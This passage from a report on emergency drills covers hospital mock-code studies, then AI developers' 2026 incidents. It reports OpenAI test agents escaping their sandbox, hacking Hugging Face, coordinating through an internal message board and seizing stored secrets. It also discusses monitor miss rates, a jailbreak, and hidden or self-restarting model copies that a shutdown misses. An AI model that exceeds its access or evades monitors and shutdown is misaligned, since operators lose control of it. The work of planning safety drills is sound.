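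The police response went much worse, although the police had held exercises too. According to The Independent, a public inquiry found that within 26 minutes of the blast the police duty officer was struggling to handle several roles at once and colleagues could hardly reach the officer by telephone. The officer denied having been overwhelmed. In 2022 the chief constable of Greater Manchester Police admitted that the force had not acted on lessons from earlier exercises that could have lightened the duty officer's load. As with Exercise Cygnus, exercises had revealed a problem that officials did not fully fix. The comparison with the hospitals is uneven because the hospitals' account comes from their own staff, while the police account comes from a public inquiry.

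### Mock cardiac arrests

Researchers can count outcomes where emergencies are common, as cardiac arrests are in hospitals. The American Heart Association estimates that about 292,000 people a year have a cardiac arrest in an American hospital, and that fewer than a quarter of the adults survive to go home. Many hospitals therefore hold mock codes, in which a team treats a mannequin on a working ward as if it were a patient in cardiac arrest.

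Andreatta, Saxton and colleagues (2011), in *Simulation-based mock codes significantly correlate with improved pediatric patient cardiopulmonary arrest survival rates*, followed a children's hospital for 48 months while organisers called mock arrests at random times and gradually increased their number. Survival after real arrests rose from 33 to about 50 per cent and stayed there for three years. The correlation between the number of mock arrests and the survival rate was 0.87, but any two things that rise over the same four years tend to correlate strongly, and the study had no comparison hospital to show what would have happened without the programme.

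A much larger study, *Hospitals with More-active Participation in Conducting Standardized In-situ Mock Codes* (Josey, Smith and colleagues, 2018), compared 26 hospitals in one American healthcare system, which together had 3,289 cardiac arrests in 2017. All the hospitals used the same scenarios, mannequins and checklists, but each decided how many mock arrests to hold. The researchers called a hospital more active if it held more than the median number for its size. The more active hospitals held a median of 17.6 mock arrests a year for every 100 beds, and the others held a median of 3.2.

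| Hospital size | Survival, more active hospitals | Survival, less active hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 beds | 35.1% | 28.9% |
| About 25 to 200 beds | 63.7% | 39.8% |
| Under 25 beds | 51.3% | 57.6% |
| All | 42.8% | 31.8% |

The difference among the smallest hospitals could easily be chance, because they had only 208 arrests in total. The overall gap of 11 percentage points would be a very large benefit if mock arrests caused it. The researchers adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were, and the result hardly changed. They also point out that death rates for all patients were about the same in the two groups, so the active hospitals were not simply better at everything.

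There are still good reasons for doubt. Hospitals that choose to hold many mock arrests may also have keener resuscitation teams or better equipment. The researchers put the odds of death in active hospitals at 0.54 to 0.72 times those elsewhere, a range that results from treating all 3,289 patients as independent evidence. But patients in the same hospital share its staff and equipment, and only 26 hospitals chose how often to practise, so the true uncertainty is wider. The medium-sized active hospitals reported survival of 63.7 per cent, far above the national figure. The researchers identified arrests from diagnosis and treatment codes, which some hospitals may have used differently.

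In the mock arrests, teams at the active hospitals did not give better chest compressions and breaths or show better teamwork, but they more often delivered an electric shock within two minutes (in 35 per cent of mock arrests against 26 per cent). Shocks help only patients with certain heart rhythms, so this advantage is probably too small to explain an 11-point gap in survival.

The most recent results are less encouraging. *Evaluation of the Effect of Mock Code Simulations on Code Blue Outcomes* (Ismail and Kattan, 2026) compared 20 real cardiac arrests at a Saudi hospital before a programme of five unannounced mock arrests with 17 after the programme began. Teams restarted the heart in 65 per cent of cases before and 76 per cent after, but the share of patients who died within 28 days rose from 40 to 53 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but the samples were small.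 Reliably detecting a rise from 65 to 76 per cent would have required roughly 240 arrests in each period.

The clearest improvement was in record-keeping. Teams wrote down the time of each two-minute pulse check in 30 per cent of arrests before the programme and 94 per cent after. The median time to the first shock rose from 6 minutes to 11, though few patients needed a shock. Good records help a hospital learn from its arrests, but a hospital that judged its programme only by record-keeping would have missed this delay.

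### Training for obstructed births

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pelvis. Staff have only minutes to free the baby, and pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm. Staff can learn the correct manoeuvres quickly. At Southmead Hospital in Bristol, which delivers about 6,000 babies a year, the practical session took 30 minutes of a one-day course, according to *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*.

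*Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011) compared births at one maternity service before and after such training. Nerve injuries fell from 30 per cent of births with shoulder dystocia to about 11 per cent. A change in recording cannot explain this drop. Trained staff might have started to record milder cases as shoulder dystocia, which would lower the rate without preventing any injuries, but injuries also fell by almost the same proportion among all vaginal births, from 0.40 to 0.14 per cent. Babies were lighter and mothers had a lower body mass index in the later period, but the researchers allowed for these differences and still found a link with the training.

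Studies like this one usually come from hospitals where someone cared enough to set up a programme and write about it, so their results may not hold elsewhere. *THISTLE*, a Scottish trial, tested whether a similar package, called PROMPT, would work outside "enthusiastic early adopter single-centres". The trial offered PROMPT to 12 large maternity units and randomly assigned them to start in groups of four, six months apart. Each unit sent four staff on a two-day course, and they then trained their colleagues. The staggered start allowed the researchers to compare units that had started with units still waiting during the same months.

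*Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of the evidence, describes a trial that measured the share of full-term babies who scored below 7 on the Apgar scale five minutes after birth. The scale rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10. Among 87,204 births, this share rose from 1.32 per cent before training to 1.59 per cent after it, so a simple before-and-after study would have made the training appear harmful. When the researchers allowed for the general trend over time, the odds of a low score were 21 per cent lower after training, with a range from 37 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. The training may therefore have helped, but it may equally have had no effect.

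Some units started early or late, and two never ran the training, so the researchers repeated the analysis using actual start dates. The benefit disappeared, with the odds of a low Apgar score 1 per cent higher after training. A real benefit should have become clearer, because units no longer counted as trained before their training began. This second analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment, since units that delayed may have differed from the rest. But together the two results give little reason to believe that the programme improved Apgar scores across Scotland.

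The trial shows that an organisation cannot assume it will get the results of a hospital that pioneered the training, but it does not refute the shoulder dystocia studies. Many things besides an emergency lower a baby's Apgar score, so a real reduction in nerve injuries could leave the average score almost unchanged. Training may also become less effective when four people attend a course and pass it on to a whole unit.

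### Whether a drill score predicts anything

Most of these studies measured the effect of holding exercises. Very few checked whether teams that did well in an exercise also did well with real patients. The best test of this comes from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, which audits the resuscitation skills of every ward and clinic. Auditors arrive on a random working day, within a period announced beforehand, with a mannequin and a randomly chosen scenario. They time and film the response, then agree on a score out of 10, with 6 needed to pass.

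Ruangsomboon, Surabenjawongse and colleagues (2023), in *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation*, compared each unit's 2015 audit score with its patients' outcomes since the previous audit, using 483 real cardiac arrests in 61 units. Each extra point was associated with 32 per cent higher odds of restarting the patient's heart, after adjustment for the type of unit and the patient's age and illnesses. For example, if one unit restarted 65 per cent of hearts, a unit scoring one point higher would restart about 71 per cent. Units with higher scores also gave shocks sooner. They seemed to send more patients home alive as well, but only 54 of the 483 survived to go home, too few to be sure.

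This is a modest success for the claim that scores reflect real ability. The audit was much closer to a no-notice exercise than to a rehearsed one, which probably helped. But the study has several weaknesses as evidence of prediction:

- The arrests happened before the audit, so the score "predicted" events that were already over. Staff who had recently treated many real patients may have scored well for that reason.
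- Auditors visited only on weekdays in office hours, while nearly two-thirds of the arrests happened on afternoon or night shifts. The people who took the audit may not have been the ones who treated the patients.
- Before the researchers added the scores, their model attributed only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in restarting hearts to differences between units, which left very little for a score to explain.
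- Average scores fell from 7.3 in 2013 to 5.8 in 2019, but the share of real patients whose hearts staff restarted did not fall with them. The hospital had added new and less experienced units, and the auditors may have become stricter.

Managers might therefore reasonably use the scores to compare wards in the same year, but a falling average did not mean that the hospital was getting worse. The study also cannot show whether failing an audit leads to improvement, because it had data on real arrests from both before and after the audit for only five units that failed, with 16 patients between them.

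Other evidence on whether exercises predict real outcomes is even weaker. In one study that Ratwatte and colleagues reviewed, surgeons in an Emergo exercise based on a real disaster made almost the same decisions as the surgeons who had treated the original patients. This suggests that the exercise posed realistic problems, but not that surgeons who do better in it also do better with real patients. In the 26 American hospitals, mock-arrest scores for resuscitation technique and teamwork did not distinguish the higher-survival group from the lower-survival group.

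There is fair evidence that frequent practice improves some hospital care, though the only randomised trial covered here found no clear benefit. There is much less evidence that exercise scores predict how people will perform in a real emergency, which is the evidence regulators need if they accept exercises as proof of capability.

### From hospital wards to rare disasters

Practice is more useful for cardiac arrests than for blowouts or bombings, partly because hospitals can repeat it more often. At the active hospitals' rate, a hospital with 400 beds would hold about 70 mock arrests a year, while a nuclear plant holds one graded exercise every two years and an offshore crew may never rehearse abandoning a burning rig. Josey and colleagues cite research in which people began to forget resuscitation training almost at once and had lost most of it within three months. The American Heart Association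 recommends short, frequent practice for this reason. An annual exercise, even if equally effective at the time, would probably leave staff unprepared for much of the year.

Hospital teams also learn quickly whether they did well, because they see whether the patient's heart restarts. They treat real cardiac arrests between mock ones, so they can notice bad habits they picked up while practicing on a mannequin. Managers of a chemical plant might run the same poor drill for ten years before they discover its flaws.

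Treating a cardiac arrest is also a stable task, with steps that fit on a card and are nearly the same in Arizona and Bangkok. In a large disaster, agencies that seldom meet have to work together, and the hardest part may be working out what is happening. The hospital results therefore transfer best to disaster tasks with similarly short, standard steps, such as raising the alarm, closing a valve or launching a lifeboat. They offer little support for claims about evacuating a city or running a week-long response.

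Similar proof would also be hard to get for disasters, because comparable events are too rare. Researchers need about 300 cardiac arrests in each group to detect a rise in survival from 32 to 43 per cent, and no country has 600 comparable bombings or oil-rig fires to study.

Organisations could use small emergencies to test whether their drill scores predict real performance, without waiting for a disaster. A chemical warehouse may have several minor leaks, false alarms and power cuts a year, and its managers could time the response to each one the way evaluators time a drill. If the shifts with the best drill scores also respond fastest to these incidents, the scores have some predictive value. A company with many sites could pool the results and have an answer within a few years, though only for emergencies small enough to happen often.

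## What has been seen of AI developers in emergencies

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish almost nothing about their emergency drills, so outsiders cannot compare drills with emergencies as investigators did after the Deepwater Horizon fire. In the summer of 2026, two of these companies faced real emergencies. In June the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off its two newest products. In July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, discovered that models it was testing had broken into another company's computers. Both events served as unplanned tests, and most of the important times are on record.

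The Anthropic and OpenAI emergencies tested different abilities. Anthropic had to withdraw a model, which means removing customers' access to it, though the developer may still run it. OpenAI eventually had to attempt a shutdown, which means stopping every running copy, including those used for training, testing and internal work.

### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On Thursday night Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without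 success.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then telephoned at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention the call, so the only source for the 90-minute demand is one unnamed person. According to the statement, the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

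Anthropic therefore took about four hours and forty minutes from the written order, or nine hours from the telephone call. It missed the 90-minute deadline by seven and a half hours. The technical work may have taken much less time than that, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other managers were still arguing with officials after they learned the order was coming.

The ability to remove a model from public use in under five hours is useful in an emergency, but several circumstances made this an easy test. Anthropic's staff had known since the morning that officials wanted the models gone, so they had time to prepare. The letter arrived at 2:21 on a Friday afternoon in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, when its engineers were presumably at work. Fable had been public for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and customers could still use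 Anthropic's older models.

One success on its own proves very little, but AI companies regularly retire old models, so they have probably practised cutting customers off many times.

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. In a dangerous emergency that would be a good outcome, since a crude control that works is better than a precise one that might fail. But a company that can only withdraw a model from everyone may hesitate to do so when the threat comes from a few users.

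Customers could also reach Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Axios gives only one time for the loss of access, so it is unclear whether these services cut customers off as quickly as Anthropic did. The government lifted its controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal, and the cloud services restored it later.

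#### Copies that kept running

The June withdrawal does not show that Anthropic could shut a model down. The government restricted who could use the models but did not tell Anthropic to stop running them. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new filter to block the reported jailbreak and measured how well it worked, and government researchers also tested the safeguards. This work would have been very hard without running the model. Anthropic also did not have to find the copies its own staff were using for research, a task OpenAI found difficult a month later.

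It's also unclear whether Anthropic would withdraw a model on its own judgement. Officials asked it to, and it refused until it received a legal order. It had an argument for refusing, as it later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the research. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

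If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, there was no emergency, and its refusal is weak evidence of how it would act in one. But the dispute exposed an undecided threshold of the kind that tabletop exercises reveal. On 12 June the company and the government had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft measure would score a jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. For the worst cases, Anthropic promises to begin "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. That could mean a better filter, and the company does not say at what score it would withdraw the model.

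### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It runs these tests with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) got out of that environment during one such test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

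The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August gives enough dates and times to reconstruct the company's response. The last column of this table shows the time since 11 July, when the agents first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's systems.

| Date | What happened | Days before or after the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices one using an unauthorised message board | 46 before |
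| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop it | 14 before |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident, take the compromised internal service offline and rebuild it | 6 before |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume | 4 before |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion | 5 after |
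| 19 July | A second monitoring alert leads staff to start stopping the test | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | 9 after |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work using this family of models has stopped | 12 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model | 14 after |
| 29 July | Staff find another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down | 18 after |

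#### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion came on 27 June. The alert worked, and responders correctly traced the odd activity to a hacking test whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. They then advised letting the test continue. They may have thought such activity was normal for a hacking test. The guards at Y-12 made a similar mistake when they took the intruders' hammering for maintenance work.

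On 5 July, staff noticed something wrong while repairing an outage and opened the incident at 19:50 UTC. They took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online five hours and 26 minutes later. They told the software's developer about the flaw the next day. This response would have looked good to an evaluator with a checklist, but it fixed one flaw without addressing the agents' search for flaws. The agents were on the internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

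The 5 July response was therefore a false pass in a real emergency. The people leading it did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although an internal team had seen an agent using it in late May and the staff on call had found it again in June.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, that they "should have". The second wording seems right, because by 5 July staff had seen forbidden internet access and an administrator-level break-in to an internal service. Either would have justified keeping the tests off until someone understood the cause.

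#### Detection

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

The alert that led to this discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there might have been no alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its part in the intrusion only from Hugging Face's investigators.

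Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents had gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A response time that was acceptable against people may be too slow against many agents working at once, though a human intruder might also have done a lot of damage in five hours.

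Conditions were harder for OpenAI's staff than for Anthropic's. The three incidents that responders investigated, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all began on a weekend. The last alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Lochbaum complained that nuclear plants drill only in weekday working hours. A company that did the same would have learned little about how it would respond to these alerts.

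#### Finding every copy

Four days passed between the alert on 19 July and the report that all work using the model family had stopped. OpenAI took six days to end all training and use of the main model, and ten days to find the last known checkpoint, a saved version of a model that can run separately from later versions.

If all the family's work had stopped by 23 July, it's hard to see what training and use was left to end on the 25th. Perhaps the models derived from the main one, which the later date also covers, did not count as part of the family on the 23rd. Or the report on the 23rd was wrong, as the discovery on the 29th suggests. Either way, the report was not good evidence that all the work had stopped.

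On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public account of the incident to say that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. Staff found the running checkpoint the next day. The update may still have been accurate, since it concerned the prototype and the checkpoint was another member of the family. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the danger was over.

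The missed checkpoint had little traffic, and OpenAI does not report that it did any harm. Still, accounting for every checkpoint is similar to taking a head count on a burning platform, which depends on a complete list of who is on board. An AI developer creates new checkpoints constantly, and different teams may run them for different purposes.

OpenAI could almost certainly shut everything down in less than ten days if it tried to do so at once. On 19 July its staff set out to stop one test, and they extended the shutdown as they learned more, so some of the delay was time spent investigating and deciding. That is a weaker excuse for the outcome on 29 July, because by then the company had meant to stop the whole family and thought it had.

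The two cases also do not show that Anthropic is better prepared than OpenAI. Anthropic had to close a few public access points to a model, and nobody has seen it try to find every internal copy. The comparison suggests only that withdrawal is much easier than shutdown, so a company's success at withdrawal should not count as evidence that it can carry out a shutdown.

#### How good is the evidence?

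Almost everything known about the response comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to study the incident, and they published 91 pages on it. But their review covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). That period ended six days before the alert that started the response. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

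OpenAI also had reasons to present itself well. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it that week, and other states had told it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. But its account includes embarrassing facts, such as the advice on 27 June and the missed checkpoint. These are probably the most reliable part, because people rarely invent evidence against themselves. If the timeline is misleading, OpenAI is more likely to have left facts out than to have made them up.

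Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI was therefore not the only company that failed to contain its agents, but this does not show how fast the other two responded.

### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI already had a system for reading its models' written reasoning and flagging signs of dangerous behaviour. It covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests in this incident. The company has since extended the system. OpenAI says if its current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

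This is a replay of old logs, and OpenAI explains that it improved the monitor's ability to catch the behaviour seen in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". The monitor won't have that advantage in a new incident, so it is like a guard force that has seen the attack plan. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an inspector is 50 per cent sure that the monitor would catch a new kind of incident. A monitor that could do so would pass the replay 99 per cent of the time. One that could not might still pass 90 per cent of the time, because its designers had adjusted it to fit this case. A pass would then raise the inspector's confidence from 50 to only 52 per cent.

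A better argument for OpenAI's claim is that the agents wrote down what they were doing in plain language, and some even wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. A monitor hardly needs special training to detect that. Even the June version would quite plausibly have flagged these logs, and OpenAI could check by running it unchanged on them. A harder test would use logs that nobody had consulted when adjusting the monitor. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta might provide some, if the companies were willing to share them.

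The replay also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that paged the security team every hour would also have paged it before the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, so responders could get so many pages that they take them less seriously, as the guards at Y-12 seem to have done with false alarms.

A perfectly timed page would have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff working as fast as they did on 19 July would have begun stopping the tests within six hours, with most of a day to spare. But if they had judged the page as they judged the 27 June alert, they would have let the tests continue. OpenAI has changed its instructions, and responders to the most severe alerts should now pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have changed the June decision.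 However, the replay tested only the software and not human judgement, which was the weakest part of the response.

OpenAI's plan after the incident includes automated attacks on its own defences, and it is building tools to halt tests across the company. It does not mention drilling the people who would have to use those tools.

### What the companies and governments have rehearsed

An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that in the company's preparedness exercises "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios." This is close to the definition of a tabletop exercise. The spokesperson did not say how often OpenAI holds the exercises, who takes part or what they have revealed. The statement came in October, so it is not evidence that the company had rehearsed anything like the July incident beforehand. Talking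 through scenarios could reveal that one team's warnings never reach another, but it could not show that a checkpoint is still running. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have privately planned for the aftermath of a catastrophe caused by AI, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. Their planning has focused on the public and political revolt that might follow, and on educating members of Congress beforehand. This may be sensible business planning, but it does little to prepare anyone for the first hours of an attack, and outsiders should not count it as emergency preparation.

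The clearest report of a live drill comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the plans of eight companies for keeping control of their models. It found an early sketch of a plan at Google DeepMind and no public plan at the others. Z.ai had no public plan either, but it told the institute in a survey that in the past 12 months it had:

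- held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation;
- written an emergency plan with thresholds for action, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour of the week;
- had the technical ability to return all users worldwide to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours.

These are the right things to have, and few companies have described their arrangements in such detail. But Z.ai was reporting on itself and did not say what the drill simulated, whether staff knew of it in advance or what went wrong. The 12-hour figure is what Z.ai says it can do, while Anthropic's five hours came from a real event. Z.ai's rollback is also a form of withdrawal, so it gives no evidence about copies inside the company.

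The other seven companies may have held drills that the institute's comparison missed, because the institute was looking for control plans and relied largely on published documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes elsewhere that Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 provided for incident readiness exercises. A policy of holding exercises is weaker evidence than a report that one took place, and such a report is much weaker evidence than a published list of the faults the exercise revealed.

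The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Z.ai an F for existential safety. The highest grade in that category was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. These grades do not help much in comparing companies' preparedness because each combines four indicators, so a reader can't tell from Z.ai's F how the judges rated its drill.

Governments have also held exercises with AI companies. The US government held its first in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, works with private companies, hosted the four-hour tabletop exercise. More than 50 experts took part, including officials from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir. CISA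 kept the scenario secret, but an organiser said it concerned current threats and how government and companies could share information about them.

Two years later, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to exchange this kind of information. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's staff had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The companies matched these clues on 20 July. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If Hugging Face noticed it before 17 July, when OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, one more question that day could have revealed the link and let OpenAI stop the agents two days before they reached its stored secrets.

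## How an AI developer could drill incident response and shutdown

OpenAI published a plan in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, that includes response times a drill could test. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and responders then have 30 minutes to clear them, so a pause should come at most about an hour after a flag. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to begin stopping the tests.

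According to OpenAI's own report, the people on call decide whether to pause, although *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic. The report adds that engineers are still working on a system to end a test when nobody answers the page. Anthropic's new tool, according to Nolan, acts before a person does. It blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

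OpenAI's planned tool for halting tests will let staff select them by type of workload, agent or task. That would have helped on 19 July, but it would not have been enough for the shutdown that followed, when staff also had to stop training and internal use.

OpenAI's plan includes no drill for the staff who would respond to an alert, but the company intends to decide who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Staff could rehearse all three decisions before the new tools are ready.

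### A claim that a drill could disprove

"We can shut our models down" is too vague for any drill to disprove. A better claim is that every running copy of model X and its derivatives stops within four hours of the decision to stop them. The four hours are only an example, but a company should choose its figure before the drill. It also has to define its terms:

- **A running copy** is any process that has the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) loaded and can compute with them. It may be serving customers, training, taking a test or helping one researcher.
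- **A derivative** is any checkpoint from the same training, or any model that someone made by training X further.
- **A copy has stopped** when its process has ended and nothing will restart it. The weights stay in storage, because investigators will need them.
- **The decision** is the moment when someone with the authority to do so gives the order.

The definitions matter, as OpenAI learned in July when staff found another checkpoint six days after reporting that the whole model family had stopped.

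Because the clock starts at the decision, a company could take two days to decide and still meet its four-hour target. An evaluator should therefore also time the response from the first sign of trouble.

### One drill from start to finish

Suppose X is an internal research model, so stopping it affects no customers. The company, times and results in this example are invented.

Three people in the company know a drill is coming: the executive who approved it, the controller who runs it, and a safety officer who can call it off if a real emergency begins. An outside evaluator picks the date at random. In the weeks before, the controller starts six extra copies of X, gives them trivial work and no tools, and records their locations on a sealed list. The planted copies let the evaluator check for missed copies without relying on the company's own register, which may be wrong.

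Each of the six planted copies of X should be easy to overlook. The first is a little-used checkpoint, like the one OpenAI's staff missed. The second runs under an unrelated name, the third on a researcher's reserved machine, the fourth on rented computers outside the company, and the fifth inside a job that uses X to grade another model's answers. The sixth belongs to a job that a scheduler restarts every morning.

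At 03:10 on a Saturday, a small script in the test environment starts leaving notes in a shared folder and trying to reach a forbidden internet address that the drill's controller owns. The script contains no AI, so the controller can end it with one command.

| Time | What happens | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | The script starts | The clock starts |
| 03:32 | The monitor flags the script and pages the engineer on call | Detection took 22 minutes |
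| 04:00 | The engineer cannot explain the activity and pauses that test | The pause came 28 minutes after the page, inside the 30-minute limit |
| 04:20 | The controller reports that another team has seen the same behaviour | The question is now whether to stop the whole family |
| 05:40 | After several calls, the deputy head of research orders every copy of X to stop | Escalation and decision took 80 minutes, because nobody knew who had the authority |
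| 08:20 | The team reports that every copy has stopped | The team believes it took 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 09:00 | The scheduler restarts one planted copy | The report was wrong |
| 11:15 | The evaluator finds the copy and the team stops it | The shutdown took 5 hours 35 minutes, so the claim fails |

If the drill had ended with the team's report at 08:20, the company would have recorded a pass with more than an hour to spare. The evaluator found the sixth copy by opening the sealed list and looking for each copy on it. A good evaluator would also search for copies that nobody planted, using records the response team does not control, such as which machines have read the weight files and which chips are still busy. A copy could have been running for eight hours, counting from the script's first action.

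Software testers similarly hide known bugs in a program and count how many the reviewers find. If the planted copies were as hard to find as real ones, the team would miss about one real copy in six, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from under 1 to 64 per cent. The evaluator learns more from the kind of copy the team missed, because one missed scheduler may restart many other jobs.

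#### The alarm that never sounds

A drill's result can depend on which signal the controller chooses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. A controller who imitated one of those eight would make detection look perfect.

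The controller should therefore choose the signal from a range that includes some that are hard to detect. If the monitor has missed it after two hours, the evaluator records a detection failure and a colleague phones the company, posing as an outside firm that has traced an intrusion to the company's servers. The team can then still practise everything that follows the alarm.

#### Starting again

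The evaluator stays for the restart, when training runs should resume from their last saved state, the suspicious test should remain off until someone with authority clears it, and the planted copies should not return. After the July incident, OpenAI restarted one workload at a time, under network restrictions and monitoring. It also moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage and began to change their encryption keys. New keys prevent people from loading a stray file again but don't stop a copy that is already running, so the evaluator has to check both.

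The after-action report would list at least three corrections: a duty officer who can order a shutdown at any hour, a shutdown tool that also blocks schedulers, and a register that draws on the storage system's own records. The evaluator should write this list and plant another self-restarting job three months later.

Stopping 10,000 chips for eight hours at $3 an hour each would waste $240,000. That is a lot for an exercise, but small compared with the losses AI developers have already accepted. Nolan reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic for several weeks, after their models attacked real systems.

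### From the tabletop to a live shutdown

A company should run a tabletop exercise before the drill above. If nobody has the authority to order a shutdown, a tabletop would reveal that with less effort. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, says that proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A tabletop is well suited to all three questions.

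Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Loss of control here means that human oversight no longer constrains an AI system. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols and exercise them regularly.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) rates warning signs from level 0 to level 5. Signs seen only in research or controlled tests are level 1, and measurable harm is one indicator of level 4. OpenAI's agents would have been hard to place on this scale because they started in a controlled test but caused harm in another company's live systems. Players in a tabletop exercise could debate that case and agree on a rule for similar ones. The researchers' institute had run two tabletop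 exercises, which showed that policymakers understood little about the consequences of losing control of AI.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists several other published frameworks and makes a distinction that affects drill design. In an accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers can stop the process, much as stock exchanges halt trading. When an AI system works against its operators, people need a planned series of escalating measures and must remove the threat before relaxing any of them. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies behind, which the self-restarting job harmlessly simulates.

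Once the tabletop exercises stop producing surprises, the company can start live tests, beginning with cheap ones that it can repeat often. The last column of this table uses the formula for runs of passes and assumes that every exercise in a year goes well.

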